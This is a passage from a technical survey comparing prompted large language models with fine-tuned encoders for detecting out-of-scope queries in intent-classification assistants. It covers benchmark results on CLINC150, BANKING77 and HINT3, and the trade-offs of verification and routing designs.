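| 75% | 15.6 | 22.0 | 71.9 | 73.3 | 40 |

In all three settings, ChatGPT scored below a system that rejects every query. With half of the intents known, it failed to reject nearly four in five out-of-scope (OOS) queries. It did better on CLINC150, whose intents are easier to tell apart, but its OOS F1 scores of 71.8, 51.4 and 41.7 were still far below UniNL's 86.1, 85.8 and 82.7.

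The errors are typical of a near shift. When a customer asked whether a top-up had been cancelled, a question from a held-out intent, ChatGPT assigned it to an intent about the charge for topping up by bank transfer. Wang and colleagues attribute most errors to a conflict between the model's general knowledge and what the labels mean in this domain. ChatGPT also made a more basic error. When the prompt listed all 150 CLINC150 intents, about 8.5% of its replies were neither a listed intent nor "unknown", such as "math" for a question about prime numbers.

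Wang and colleagues then added examples to the prompt. To keep the prompt short enough, they used between 5 and 40 known intents, always with 20 unseen ones. UniNL was fine-tuned on the full training data, while ChatGPT was given five queries per intent.

| Known intents | ChatGPT, OOS recall | UniNL, OOS recall | ChatGPT, OOS F1 | UniNL, OOS F1 | Reject every query, OOS F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
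| 5 | 88.9 | 90.9 | 92.9 | 92.6 | 89 |
| 10 | 79.5 | 89.1 | 86.2 | 88.3 | 80 |
| 20 | 65.8 | 87.9 | 76.3 | 81.9 | 67 |
| 30 | 47.6 | 78.1 | 61.9 | 76.6 | 57 |
| 40 | 32.8 | 77.3 | 47.2 | 76.5 | 50 |

F1 fell partly because the share of OOS queries in the test shrinks from 80% to a third as the list grows, so ChatGPT's 92.9 is less impressive than it looks. But recall doesn't depend on that share, and ChatGPT's recall fell from 88.9% to 32.8%, while UniNL's fell from 90.9% to 77.3%.

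Giving the model more examples did not reliably improve its rejection of out-of-scope queries. With 40 known intents, out-of-scope recall was 31.9% with no examples, 45.6% with one per intent, 40.9% with three and 32.8% with five. In-scope accuracy rose from 67.3% with no examples to 86.8% with five. One likely reason is that the examples show the model queries that belong to each intent, but not where the intent ends.

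### GPT-4o and longer lists

These results are mostly out of date. In *Navigating the Unknown*, Sali and Toraman (2025) ran a similar test with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and got much better results. They also prevented invalid labels by defining each intent as a tool (a function the model can call), adding a "fallback" tool for everything else, and requiring the model to call one of them.

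With half of the intents known and only their names in the prompt, GPT-4o had an out-of-scope F1 of 71.6 on BANKING77 and 84.5 on CLINC150. Adding ten examples per intent raised the CLINC150 score to 90.6. With names alone, ChatGPT had scored 33.8 on BANKING77 and 51.4 on CLINC150. The splits and prompts differ, but the gap is so large that most of it must come from the difference between the models.

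The BANKING77 result is still weak, since rejecting every query would score about 67. UniNL and KNN-CL scored 81 to 82 in the ChatGPT study, though on different test queries. Sali and Toraman's own encoder scored only 61.1, but they kept it frozen and trained a small classifier on top.

On BANKING77, adding ten examples per intent also lowered OOS recall, from 66.0% to 54.9%, while raising the F1 on known intents from 77.2 to 90.6. Using 45 per intent lowered recall slightly further. Recall fell even though the few-shot prompt included some near misses, such as a request to cancel an account when the assistant could only cancel a credit card. Sali and Toraman suspect the cause is BANKING77's labels, some of which are misleading or overlap. On CLINC150, adding examples raised OOS recall from 82.9% to 87.1%.

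They also tried shortening the list by showing the model only the five intents whose embeddings were closest to the query. This cut recall on BANKING77 from 66.0% to 58.9% when the prompt gave only the intent names, but raised it from 54.9% to 58.6% when the prompt included ten examples per intent.

The next table compares the OOS F1 of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash (a small, fast Google model) and Llama 3.1-70B in a separate set of runs. DSTC Finance contains customer-support queries, and BIT3-ins contains queries from real insurance assistants.

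| Dataset | Prompt | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Llama 3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | Names only | 83.9 | 67.3 | 66.7 |
| CLINC150 | Ten examples | 90.6 | 87.9 | 69.9 |
| DSTC Finance | Names only | 91.1 | 67.2 | 82.4 |
| DSTC Finance | Ten examples | 94.5 | 95.1 | 91.5 |
| BIT3-ins | Names only | 80.1 | 61.5 | 58.0 |
| BIT3-ins | Ten examples | 80.3 | 74.1 | 68.9 |

The two weaker models trail GPT-4o most when they are given only the intents' names. With ten examples, Gemini comes within three points of GPT-4o on CLINC150 and passes it on DSTC Finance, so GPT-4o's advantage is partly that it is better at guessing what an intent covers from its name. Llama 2 70B, which has the same number of parameters as Llama 3.1-70B, had an OOS F1 of 57.0 in a smaller zero-shot test by Wang and colleagues, but the two tests are too different to measure progress exactly.

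Sali and Toraman also repeated the test of longer lists. They fixed 38 unseen CLINC150 intents and raised the number of known ones from 37 to 74 to 112. GPT-4o's OOS recall fell from 87.4% to 82.1% to 78.7% with names only, and from 91.0% to 86.8% to 78.1% with ten examples per intent. These declines are mild compared with that of ChatGPT, which lost more than half of its recall between 5 and 40 intents. GPT-4o's decline was steeper on BIT3-ins, where many intents have only about five examples, and recall with examples dropped from 87.9% to 63.7% as the list grew from 17 to 51 intents.

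### Claude Haiku 4.5 against RoBERTa

*When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, by Rodrigues and Vas, reports the result that most clearly favours prompting. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, the names of all 150 CLINC150 intents and let it answer "oos" (out of scope). They trained RoBERTa-base to predict "oos" as an extra class, using the 250 out-of-scope queries in the training data.

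| System | In-scope accuracy | OOS recall | OOS F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, names only | 89.2 | 85.6 | 85.0 |
| RoBERTa-base, fine-tuned | 96.0 | 58.1 | 73.0 |

Claude rejected far more of the out-of-scope queries with no training examples, but RoBERTa was nearly seven points more accurate on in-scope queries, so the two systems sit at different operating points. A fine-tuned RoBERTa with a distance score has an AUROC of 0.984 on this dataset, so RoBERTa's low recall here probably has more to do with the cut-off than with the encoder's ability to tell the queries apart. The test also uses CLINC150's own out-of-scope queries, which are the easier kind.

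Rodrigues and Vas make a stronger case by changing the intents. They split the 150 intents between two imaginary apps and fine-tuned RoBERTa on the first. It got 96.8% of that app's queries right and none of the second app's, because its output layer has no entries for the new intents. Claude, with the relevant list in its prompt, got 94.3% right for the first app and 93.9% for the second.

The 0% follows from how a classifier works, so it is not very informative. A fairer comparison is with a nearest-neighbour classifier on frozen embeddings, which can also take new intents without training. With MiniLM embeddings and five stored queries per intent, it reached 64.2% on CLINC150 with out-of-scope queries included, while Claude reached 88.5% with no stored queries. This comparison is probably better evidence for prompting than the one with RoBERTa, because the developer of a new assistant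 would be choosing between these two methods.

Claude took a median of 981 milliseconds per query, compared with 2.4 for RoBERTa, and cost $0.25 per thousand queries. A one-second delay on every request is a problem for a voice assistant.

### Broad intents and long lists in a controlled test

Public benchmarks can't show why a longer list of intents makes it harder to reject out-of-scope text, because their intents differ in many ways at once. Arora, Jain and Merugu (2024) studied this question directly in *Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs*, after comparing seven models on real messages.

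That comparison used the three HINT3 chatbots and three sets of shopping queries from Amazon. The prompts were more elaborate than those above, with the most similar training queries for each intent, a description of each intent written by Claude 3 Sonnet, and an instruction to reason step by step. The prompted models were compared with SetFit, a sentence encoder fine-tuned on pairs of training queries.

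Average OOS recall was 64% for Mistral Large, 60% for Claude 3 Haiku, 46% for Claude 3 Sonnet and 25% for Claude Instant, the lowest of the seven. SetFit reached 38%, or 49% after extra training on copies of its own queries with keywords removed or replaced by random letters, which were labelled OOS. Recall varied widely between datasets. On the HINT3 gaming chatbot, SetFit without the extra training rejected 80% of the OOS messages and the best large model 60%. On questions from a shopping forum, no system rejected more than 27%.

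For the controlled test, Arora and colleagues wrote queries for 20 narrow intents about shopping for laptops, such as asking for one under a certain price or one with easy returns. They made broader intents by merging up to five narrow ones, then varied the breadth and number of intents. They repeated each setting on ten random datasets.

OOS detection got worse as the intents became broader and as the list of intents grew longer, and it declined significantly faster for the large models than for SetFit. Breadth hardly affected the large models' accuracy on in-scope queries, but a longer list lowered it. A model can therefore pick the right broad intent for in-scope queries and still fail to recognize queries that fall outside it, plausibly because a label that covers price, warranty and delivery leaves the model to infer that questions about battery life are excluded.

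The size of the gap is less certain, because Arora and colleagues measured it by AUROC and scored the two kinds of model differently. SetFit got a graded score, its highest class score. A large model got 1 if it named an intent and 0 if it rejected the query. With only two possible scores, many pairs of an ID and an OOS query tie, and a tie counts as half. If the model accepts a share $a$ of ID queries and rejects a share $r$ of OOS queries, then

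$$\text{AUROC} = ar + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[a(1-r) + (1-a)r\big] = \frac{a+r}{2}$$

The first term is the share of pairs in the right order, and the bracket is the share of ties. The AUROC of a verdict is therefore the average of two rates at one operating point. The ten invented transfer queries scored earlier by cosine similarity had an AUROC of 0.88. A detector that reports only whether each score reaches 0.70 accepts four of the five ID queries and rejects four of the five OOS ones, which lowers the AUROC to 0.80.

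Scoring verdicts in this way usually understates what a large model could do with a graded score. A model that becomes more lenient as the list grows also loses AUROC, even if it could still rank the queries correctly. The test therefore shows that large models' verdicts get worse faster than encoders' do, and a deployed assistant would act on those verdicts. It doesn't prove that large models' ability to tell OOS queries apart also declines faster.

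Arora and colleagues then found some evidence that Mistral-7B's internal vectors contain information about scope that its written answers don't reflect. They removed the out-of-scope option from the prompt and had the model pick the closest intent. They then took the model's vector at the last token of the prompt and rejected the query if that vector's average cosine similarity to those of the intent's training queries was too low. Out-of-scope recall rose from 46.5% to 71.5% for the mattress shop, from 37.6% to 78.2% for the supplement shop, and from 20.5% to 95.0% for the gaming site. In-scope accuracy fell each time, and on the gaming site it went from 68.9% to 41.1%, a drop few businesses would accept.

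### Wording as a threshold

When a model outputs a verdict, the prompt's wording sets the operating point. *Prompting for the Unknown* (Grote, Hariharan and Weinhardt, 2026) compared two prompts on three intent datasets, with a fifth of the classes unknown. The first asked which class a query belonged to and told the model to answer "unknown" if unsure. The second asked whether the query was an outlier with a different intent.

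Across four open-weight models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, the outlier question gave higher OOS recall and F1, while the "unknown" option gave higher precision. Grote and colleagues think that asking about outliers makes the model look for differences, so it finds more of them, including some that don't matter. The outlier question doesn't identify the intent, so a system that uses it needs a second prompt to classify the queries it accepts.

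Neither version solves the problem. With the "unknown" option, a majority vote of the four models rejected 42% of the queries from unknown classes, while a majority vote of three few-shot classifiers rejected 38%.

Other changes in wording have effects of similar size. Wang and colleagues tried four rewordings of their prompt with Llama 2 70B, and all lowered OOS recall, from 49.5% to between 28.4% and 42.0%. Putting the query before the instructions was one of the worst. *Reject or Not?* (2025), a benchmark of commands that a smart-home assistant should refuse, found that a prompt written for the task scored roughly ten points higher on the hard queries than a generic one, though large gaps between models remained. A developer can only choose between prompts by testing them on OOS queries, which a new assistant lacks. Choosing a threshold also requires OOS queries, but a developer can try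 another value without rerunning the model, whereas each new prompt requires running the whole test set again.

### Getting a graded score from a prompted model

When a model's weights are public, a developer can use its probabilities instead of its verdict. The model assigns a probability to every token it could write, so a program can compute how probable each label is as a reply, including the out-of-scope label. The simplest method multiplies the probabilities of a label's tokens, as in generative fine-tuning, and rescales the results to add up to 1 over all labels. One minus the probability of the out-of-scope label would be a natural detection score, and a developer could set a threshold on it.

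In *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, Cook and Song (2026) compared scores based on token probabilities with two alternatives: asking the model how confident it is, and measuring the share of ten sampled replies that agreed. They tested eleven open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, on five datasets, one of which was CLINC150 with "oos" as a 151st label. The methods based on token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.77, compared with 0.57 to 0.66 for the alternatives.

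These AUROCs measure something different from those in the rest of this literature. They are the probability that a correct label gets more confidence than a wrong one, whether or not the query is in scope. A model that confidently assigns OOS queries to intents would do badly on this measure, but so would one that confuses two known intents. Cook and Song did not test how well the probability of "oos" separates in-scope queries from OOS ones. Their result is a good reason to test this, and also a reason to distrust the confidence a model states in words.

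The calculation takes a lot of compute when the label list is long, since the model has to score 151 names for each query. Cook and Song score only the positions where the names diverge. Several names may begin with "credit", for example, so the next token has to be scored, but once only one name remains, its other tokens do not need scoring. This removed 92% of the decoding steps on CLINC150.

### Size, reasoning and the newest models

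*Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (Ganesh, Dozier and Seals, 2026) is the broadest study of prompted models for intents. It tests 41 models with 135 million to 9 billion parameters on eight zero-shot datasets. Its prompts require the model to choose exactly one of the listed labels, and it doesn't test abstention based on confidence, so it doesn't measure whether the models can reject out-of-scope text.

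Ganesh and colleagues found that training a model to follow instructions improved its choices among known intents more than moderate increases in size did. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters had an average score of 0.632, against 0.600 for the 7-billion-parameter version without that training. The instruction-tuned 7B version scored 0.625, so the extra size didn't help, although the instruction-tuned 0.5B version reached only 0.274. The instruction-tuned version was better in all six pairs of models that they could compare cleanly.

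The same may not hold for rejection. In Wang and colleagues' test with 20 known intents and no examples, GPT-4 was right on 87.5% of in-scope queries and ChatGPT on 74.8%, but their OOS recall was almost identical (49.5% and 48.5%). In the Amazon study, Claude 3 Sonnet rejected fewer OOS messages than Claude 3 Haiku, a smaller and faster model. In Grote and colleagues' experiments, the 8-billion-parameter Llama was the weakest of the four models, but the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 was among the best, along with a Llama five times its size.

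There is almost no evidence on reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. Sali and Toraman left them for future work, and Cook and Song turned chains of thought off because of their cost. Ganesh and colleagues included three small reasoning models but allowed only 20 tokens of output. The smallest used all 20 on its reasoning and scored zero on one dataset, so that score does not measure its ability to classify. Arora and colleagues and Grote and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning in all their prompts, so they have no results without it to compare. In the only direct comparison, which is old, Wang and colleagues had Llama 2 70B give its reason before its answer, and OOS recall fell from 49.5% to 42.0%. Llama 2 was not trained to reason at length, and a model that is might well check a query against each intent more carefully.

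The most recent numbers, for the Claude 5.5 and GPT-6 families, come from Marín (2026), in *ZeroPoint*, published in November. He gave six hosted models 900 cases, each with a text, a list of 4 to 9 options, and "None of these". The texts were everyday requests and support tickets, and in half of the cases no listed option was right. For some tickets, he had removed the correct queue from the list (a near shift). In other cases, the text was a film review or a newsgroup post (a far shift).

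The competing system was ZeroPoint, his own small encoder, at 89 megabytes. The last column gives the share of cases with no right option in which the system still picked one with at least 90% confidence.

| System | Correct decisions | Confident wrong picks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 57.0% | 1.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 59.6% | 1.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60.3% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 58.0% | 22.7% |
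| GPT-6.1 Terra | 58.9% | 24.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 59.9% | 26.0% |
| ZeroPoint | 53.6% | 7.8% |

The scores in the first column are poor, especially since a system that always answered "None of these" would get 50%. But they reflect two skills, because a system can lose points by choosing the wrong queue for a ticket as well as by failing to reject one. These tickets are hard to sort, and ZeroPoint found the right queue for only about a quarter of them.

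The second column covers rejection alone. GPT-6.1 Sol rejected at most 74% of the cases it should have rejected, since it made a confident pick in the other 26%. The low figures for the Claude models could mean that they reject more, or only that they state lower confidence when they pick something. Cook and Song found stated confidence to be the least informative kind. Within each family, larger models did slightly better overall, with about two to three points between the smallest and the largest. Marín ran all the models with their default settings, and median response times of 0.8 to 2.3 seconds leave little time for long reasoning.

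Marín's comparison shows that an encoder can also take a new list of intents without retraining, though it deserves some caution because he built both the benchmark and the encoder. The encoder, ZeroPoint, reads the text and the options together, as a prompted model does. It rejected 68% of the cases without a right option, and it runs on an ordinary processor in 42 milliseconds. Marín removed the correct option from 30% of its training lists, so that the right answer was none of them, and he found through ablations that most of its ability to reject came from those lists.

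## The view that encoders and large models should be combined

A fine-tuned encoder classifies queries with known intents accurately within milliseconds, but it often assigns an unfamiliar query to one of those intents. A prompted large model tends to reject more unfamiliar queries, but it is slow, costs money on every call and gets worse at rejecting them as its list of intents grows. Supporters of combined systems want the encoder to classify queries and the large model to judge whether they are in scope, ideally through a narrower task than matching each query against 150 intents.

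In Sali and Toraman's tests on BANKING77 with half of the intents known, their small encoder with a confidence threshold had an F1 of 92.7 on the known intents but rejected only 42.5% of the OOS queries. GPT-4o, given only the intents' names, rejected about two thirds of the OOS queries but classified queries with known intents less accurately.

Combining the two kinds of model also helps only if they fail on different queries. Grote and colleagues checked this by comparing the majority vote of their four large models with that of their three few-shot classifiers. The phi coefficient, a correlation between two yes-or-no outcomes, was 0.50 for errors on known classes but 0.14 for errors on unknown ones, so the two groups' errors overlap less on the queries they should reject.

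There is less to gain from this than one might expect. The large models accepted 58% of the queries from unknown classes and the classifiers accepted 62%. With a phi of 0.14, the share that both accepted is

$$0.58 \times 0.62 + 0.14\sqrt{0.58 \times 0.42 \times 0.62 \times 0.38} \approx 0.39$$

Even a perfect rule for choosing between the two votes would therefore reject only about 61% of these queries. Rejecting every query that either group rejects would also reach 61%, but it would include the false alarms of both groups.

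### Verifying one proposed intent

Sali and Toraman's own design uses the large model to check the encoder. Suppose a customer asks the transfer assistant, "what is in my account?" The encoder picks the best-matching intent, say send_money, however low its confidence. GPT-4o then receives that intent's name, up to 45 sample queries for it and the customer's message, and answers "yes" or "no". If it answers "no", the system treats the message as out of scope.

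The prompt stays short no matter how many intents the assistant has. Showing GPT-4o 45 examples for each of 75 CLINC150 intents would put 3,375 queries in the prompt, while checking a single intent needs only 45. GPT-4o also doesn't have to choose between similar labels, which the encoder already does well.

Sali and Toraman wrote three versions of the prompt. The balanced version asks neutrally whether the message fits. The OOD-focused version tells the model to look for subtle differences. The contrastive version adds sample queries from the encoder's second and third choices as examples of what does not belong. The table compares these versions with the encoder alone and GPT-4o alone, with half of the intents known.

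| Method | BANKING77, known-intent F1 | BANKING77, OOS recall | BANKING77, OOS F1 | CLINC150, known-intent F1 | CLINC150, OOS recall | CLINC150, OOS F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder with threshold | 92.7 | 42.5 | 61.1 | 95.9 | 56.0 | 70.4 |
| GPT-4o, ten examples per intent | 90.6 | 54.9 | 68.9 | 94.8 | 87.1 | 90.6 |
| Verification, balanced | 93.0 | 62.7 | 75.0 | 95.8 | 96.8 | 96.2 |
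| Verification, OOD-focused | 89.7 | 84.0 | 85.9 | 90.5 | 99.4 | 93.6 |
| Verification, contrastive | 93.3 | 70.7 | 80.2 | 95.5 | 96.4 | 95.7 |

These are among the best near-shift results without fine-tuning a large model. However, the two highest OOS F1 scores, 96.2 and 85.9, come from different prompts. A developer who used the balanced prompt for both datasets would get 75.0 on BANKING77. Developers would need OOS queries to choose the better prompt in advance.

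The gains are also smaller on the three sets of queries from real assistants. The contrastive prompt had an OOS F1 of about 88 on all three, only one to three points above the best result from GPT-4o alone. Many of these intents have very few examples, which leaves both the encoder and the check with less information.

Verification nearly closes the gap between large models on CLINC150. Given only the intents' names, GPT-4o led Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1-70B by about 17 points of OOS F1. With the balanced check, the three scored 96.2, 95.4 and 95.4 respectively. The choice of model still matters a little on the insurance queries, where GPT-4o scored 88.5 with the contrastive check, Gemini 85.6 and Llama 84.9.

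A longer list of intents also harms a combined system less than it harms a large model alone. When Sali and Toraman raised the number of known CLINC150 intents from 37 to 112, OOS recall with the balanced check fell from 97.9% to 94.9%, while GPT-4o alone lost about 9 to 13 points.

The design has two drawbacks. The large model can only accept or reject the intent the encoder proposes, so it can't correct a wrong one. At best, the customer then has to rephrase a request that the assistant could have handled. The system also calls the large model for every query, even when the encoder's confidence is very high. Prompting with one intent uses fewer tokens than prompting with the full list, but it doesn't reduce the number of calls.

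### Routing only the uncertain queries

Routing reduces calls to the large model by using it only when the encoder is uncertain. Arora and colleagues built such a system around SetFit, which they trained on the usual examples plus altered copies labelled OOS. They estimate its uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout, running the same query several times while randomly switching off a tenth of the network's units. If the predicted label changes between runs, the system sends the query to the large model.

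The table gives averages over their six datasets.

| System | F1 | Latency in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| SetFit alone | 0.658 | 0.030 |
| Claude 3 Haiku alone | 0.736 | 2.345 |
| Routing to Haiku, 5 runs | 0.680 | 0.748 |
| Routing to Haiku, 20 runs | 0.697 | 1.287 |
| Mistral Large alone | 0.735 | 3.867 |
| Routing to Mistral Large, 20 runs | 0.701 | 1.657 |

Arora and colleagues say the combined system comes within about 2% of the large model at half the latency. The 2% figure leaves out the shopping-forum questions, on which SetFit does worst. With those questions included, routing to Haiku closes half of the gap between SetFit and Haiku, leaving the combined system about four points behind Haiku.

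The latency could be lower than the table suggests. SetFit's 20 passes ran one after another at 30 milliseconds each, which accounts for 0.6 of the average 1.287 seconds. The remaining time implies that about 30% of the queries went to Haiku. Running the passes as one batch would probably cut the average to about 0.7 seconds.

*Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* describes a simpler router called UDRIL. Its encoder is DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, trained only on the known intents. UDRIL rebuilds the query's embedding from a small dictionary of vectors learned from the training queries. A large error means the query is unlike anything in training, so UDRIL sends it to Llama 3.1 8B. The prompt defines the encoder's three most likely intents, and Llama outputs one of them or "out of scope".

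*Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* reports F1 for three thresholds and for sending every query to Llama. The HINT3 figures are averages over the dataset's three chatbots. The deployed assistant is the one with 42 intents.

| Queries sent to Llama | HINT3, tuned Llama | HINT3, untuned Llama | Deployed assistant, tuned Llama | Deployed assistant, untuned Llama |
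|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 0.722 | 0.607 | 0.852 | 0.831 |
| Moderate | 0.752 | 0.624 | 0.857 | 0.826 |
| Many | 0.761 | 0.628 | 0.853 | 0.790 |
| All | 0.757 | 0.623 | 0.850 | 0.748 |

Sending every query to the tuned Llama works no better than sending only the uncertain ones, so the encoder's confident answers are about as good as Llama's. On the deployed assistant, results get worse as the untuned Llama receives more queries. Routing limits the damage from a poor large model, which is an advantage for a business that can't fine-tune one.

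When it routes many queries, the tuned version also beats Arora and colleagues' routers on HINT3, where those routers average about 0.725 with much larger models. But the paper gives no latency figures, and its best HINT3 results come from the threshold that saves the fewest calls.

Chen and Wang, in *On Collaborating Small and Large Models For Few-shot Intent Detection*, use a large model to generate extra training data for the small model and later to refine the small model's candidate intents with intent descriptions.

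### Comparing the query with a large model's own vectors

Arora and colleagues' other design works in two steps. Mistral-7B, not an encoder, picks the closest intent, and the system then checks the query against the model's internal vectors for that intent. On the HINT3 gaming site, out-of-scope recall rose from 20.5% to 95.0%, but in-scope accuracy fell from 68.9% to 41.1%.

Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on the share of messages that are out of scope. About 68% of the gaming site's test messages are out of scope, so overall accuracy rose from 35.7% to 78.0%. If only 10% were out of scope and each version's error rates on in-scope and out-of-scope messages stayed the same, accuracy would fall from about 64% to 47%. The two versions would be equally accurate if about 27% of messages were out of scope. A looser threshold would reduce the loss but give up some of the gain.

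The next table compares this method with UDRIL, using a tuned Llama and the threshold that routes many queries.

| Chatbot | Method | In-scope accuracy | OOS recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mattress shop | Mistral-7B vectors | 76.7% | 71.5% | 0.751 |
| Mattress shop | UDRIL | 75.9% | 84.0% | 0.784 |
| Supplement shop | Mistral-7B vectors | 73.6% | 78.2% | 0.766 |
| Supplement shop | UDRIL | 83.0% | 74.4% | 0.791 |
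| Gaming site | Mistral-7B vectors | 41.1% | 95.0% | 0.739 |
| Gaming site | UDRIL | 55.7% | 74.8% | 0.710 |

UDRIL has the better balance on the two shops, and on the gaming site the method that rejects more has the higher F1. But the vector method needs no fine-tuning, so one copy of Mistral can serve many assistants. Its second step adds only about 300 milliseconds on a single GPU, because the model rereads the prompt without generating any text. The method needs access to the model's internal vectors, which rules out most commercial models.

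### What routing saves, and what happens to new intents

*When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* reports a median response time of about one second per query for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.4 milliseconds for RoBERTa. One in twenty of Haiku's replies took longer than 1,787 milliseconds, while Rodrigues and Vas put the limit for a natural conversation at about 500 milliseconds.

If a router sends one query in ten to Claude, the bill falls from $0.25 to $0.025 per thousand queries, and nine in ten customers get an answer almost at once. But the slowest 5% of queries are the slower half of Claude's queries, which still take about a second or more. To keep 95% of replies under 500 milliseconds, the router could send Claude only about one query in twenty.

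Rodrigues and Vas recommend adding a large model to a fast classifier to handle OOS queries, but did not build such a system. They also suggest using the large model as a fallback for noisy speech. They had a synthetic voice read out 120 CLINC150 queries, added noise and transcribed the recordings. At the highest noise level, Claude classified 92.5% correctly and a classifier based on word counts 80.0%. They did not include RoBERTa in this test, so it is unknown whether Claude would also outperform a fine-tuned encoder.

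Their experiment with two imaginary apps suggests that combined systems can fail when the intents change. A RoBERTa trained on the first app's intents got 0% of the second app's queries right, and putting a large model behind it would not necessarily help. In the verification design, the encoder would propose an old intent and the large model could only reject it. UDRIL has the same problem, since its Llama chooses between three intents that come from the encoder. The tuned Llama adapts fairly well, and after training on the supplement shop's intent definitions it gave comparable results on the other two HINT3 chatbots. But UDRIL's encoder, DistilBERT, still needs retraining whenever the list of intents changes.

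### Whether the second stage should be a large model

Castillo-López, de Chalendar and Semmar (2025), in *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations*, found that the large model is not always better at judging queries that are difficult for the encoder, although most of these comparisons assume it is. They trained BERT five times on ten examples per intent and measured how much the five copies' probabilities varied. When the variation is high, BERT alone rejects the query, while their combined system sends it to a large model with a shortened list of the intents to which BERT assigns the highest probabilities.

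On MIntRec2.0, a set of conversations from TV shows with 30 intents, OOS F1 fell from 49.4 with BERT alone to 29.5 when BERT routed queries to a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, and to 7.4 with Llama 3 70B. Routing sends the large model queries that the encoder would otherwise reject, so it can lower OOS recall but not raise it. It improves OOS F1 only if the large model accepts many of the in-scope queries without also accepting the OOS ones.

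BERT's 49.4 is not a good result either. BERT got only 10.5% of in-scope queries right, probably because it rejected most of them, while the DeepSeek system got 41.7% right. On MPGT, a set of conversations with a hospital's receptionist robot, the DeepSeek system did raise OOS F1, from 40.7 to 45.0, but the set has only 29 dialogues, so the gain may come from a handful of utterances. Routing with the shortened list cut average latency by a little over 40%, from 4.04 to 2.24 seconds with Llama.

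In *Not All Fallbacks Are Failures*, Schneider, Mercier and colleagues (2026) present the year's most relevant evidence from a deployed system. They collected 3,030 different messages on which a German smartwatch assistant's classifier had low confidence. A router would send these messages to a large model. About 71% were accidental activations, such as background speech from a television, 24% were requests that the assistant supported, and only 3.4% were clear requests that it didn't support.

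Schneider and colleagues compared two classifiers on frozen embeddings with three small LLMs at sorting the intended messages into 18 skills, with extra labels for unclear and unsupported requests. The better classifier had an average F1 across the labels of 0.810, against 0.727 for the best LLM, Gemma 4 E4B. The classifier took about 40 milliseconds per message, almost all of it for the embedding, and Gemma took 270. Giving the LLMs only the top five intents from another classifier lowered F1 for two of the three.

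This is strong evidence against using a small prompted model as the second stage when labelled data exists. But the classifiers learned from several hundred labelled low-confidence messages, which a new assistant doesn't have. Schneider and colleagues also turned off the language models' reasoning and used none of the large commercial models.

Their test of separating intended messages from accidental ones also shows that a model's verdicts can be poor even when its token probabilities separate the two classes well. With examples in its prompt, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 labelled almost everything as intended, and its accuracy was 44.8%. Its token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.926 on the same messages, so a better threshold would have fixed much of the problem. Anyone who uses an open-weight model as a second stage should probably threshold its probabilities instead of taking its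 verdict.

Xu and colleagues use no large model. Their MiniLM detector first rejects OOS queries, and two stages of SmolLM then sort the rest. When they removed the detector and had SmolLM reject queries while sorting, OOS F1 on CLINC150 with half of the intents known fell from 92.0 to 70.2. On BANKING77 it fell from 88.2 to 82.9. Some of the benefit of combined systems may therefore come from separating rejection from sorting, regardless of model size. Xu and colleagues also call large-model routing costly and unstable when queries drift, but they did not test it.

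### Queries on which the encoder is confidently wrong

The main objection to routing is that an OOS query never reaches the large model if the encoder is confident about it. If the router's threshold sends the lowest-scoring 5% of in-scope queries to the large model, the share of OOS queries it fails to send is the encoder's FPR95. For a fine-tuned RoBERTa with the Mahalanobis distance, FPR95 was 12.3% on CLINC150 but 58.2% on held-out news topics. On near shifts like the second, the large model would therefore receive fewer than half of the OOS texts.

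In UDRIL's tests on real messages, the strictest threshold sent Llama 70% of the supplement shop's OOS messages, 84% of the mattress shop's and 79% of the gaming site's. DistilBERT cannot reject messages, so it wrongly accepted the remaining 16% to 30%. At the loosest threshold, 96% to 98% reached Llama.

Llama then caused most of the remaining errors. On the supplement shop, for example, 96% of the OOS messages reached Llama but the system rejected only 74.4%, so Llama accepted about 22% of all OOS messages and DistilBERT kept only 4%. The other two chatbots show the same pattern. Confident errors by the encoder are therefore a small problem if the router sends most difficult queries to the large model, but a serious one if it is built to save money.

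The encoder is also likely to be confidently wrong when users' queries differ from its training data. Arora and colleagues trained SetFit on queries from a shopping assistant and tested it on forum questions about a wider range of products. SetFit alone had an F1 of 0.459 and Haiku alone had 0.619, but routing between them reached only 0.485. On the supplement shop, where training and test queries came from the same chatbot, routing closed about 70% of the gap between the two models. F1 here measures both sorting in-scope queries and rejecting OOS ones. Even Haiku rejected only 3.6% of the OOS forum questions, so most of routing's shortfall there was in sorting in-scope queries.

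We can't tell how often this happens from Schneider and colleagues' dataset, because it includes only messages that the assistant's classifier was unsure about. Verification avoids the problem by checking every query, but this requires a large-model call each time. Sali and Toraman held out intents from a single domain using BANKING77, but none of the routing experiments described here did so, so it is unclear how many near-shift queries a router would miss on that benchmark.

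## Whether the encoders were tested fairly

Three of the results that most favour large models compare them with a trained encoder, but in each case similar encoders have done better in other papers or with a different threshold. Part of the large models' lead may therefore come from weak baselines. The benchmarks also have flaws, some of which favour encoders.

### RoBERTa on the held-out banking intents

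Liu and colleagues report one encoder result for near shifts. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with all the labels for half of CLINC150's banking intents and treated the other half as OOD. The table shows the AUROCs.

| Fine-tuned model | Mahalanobis | Cosine | MSP | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 0.958 | 0.964 | 0.936 | 0.930 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.821 | 0.793 | 0.670 | 0.717 |

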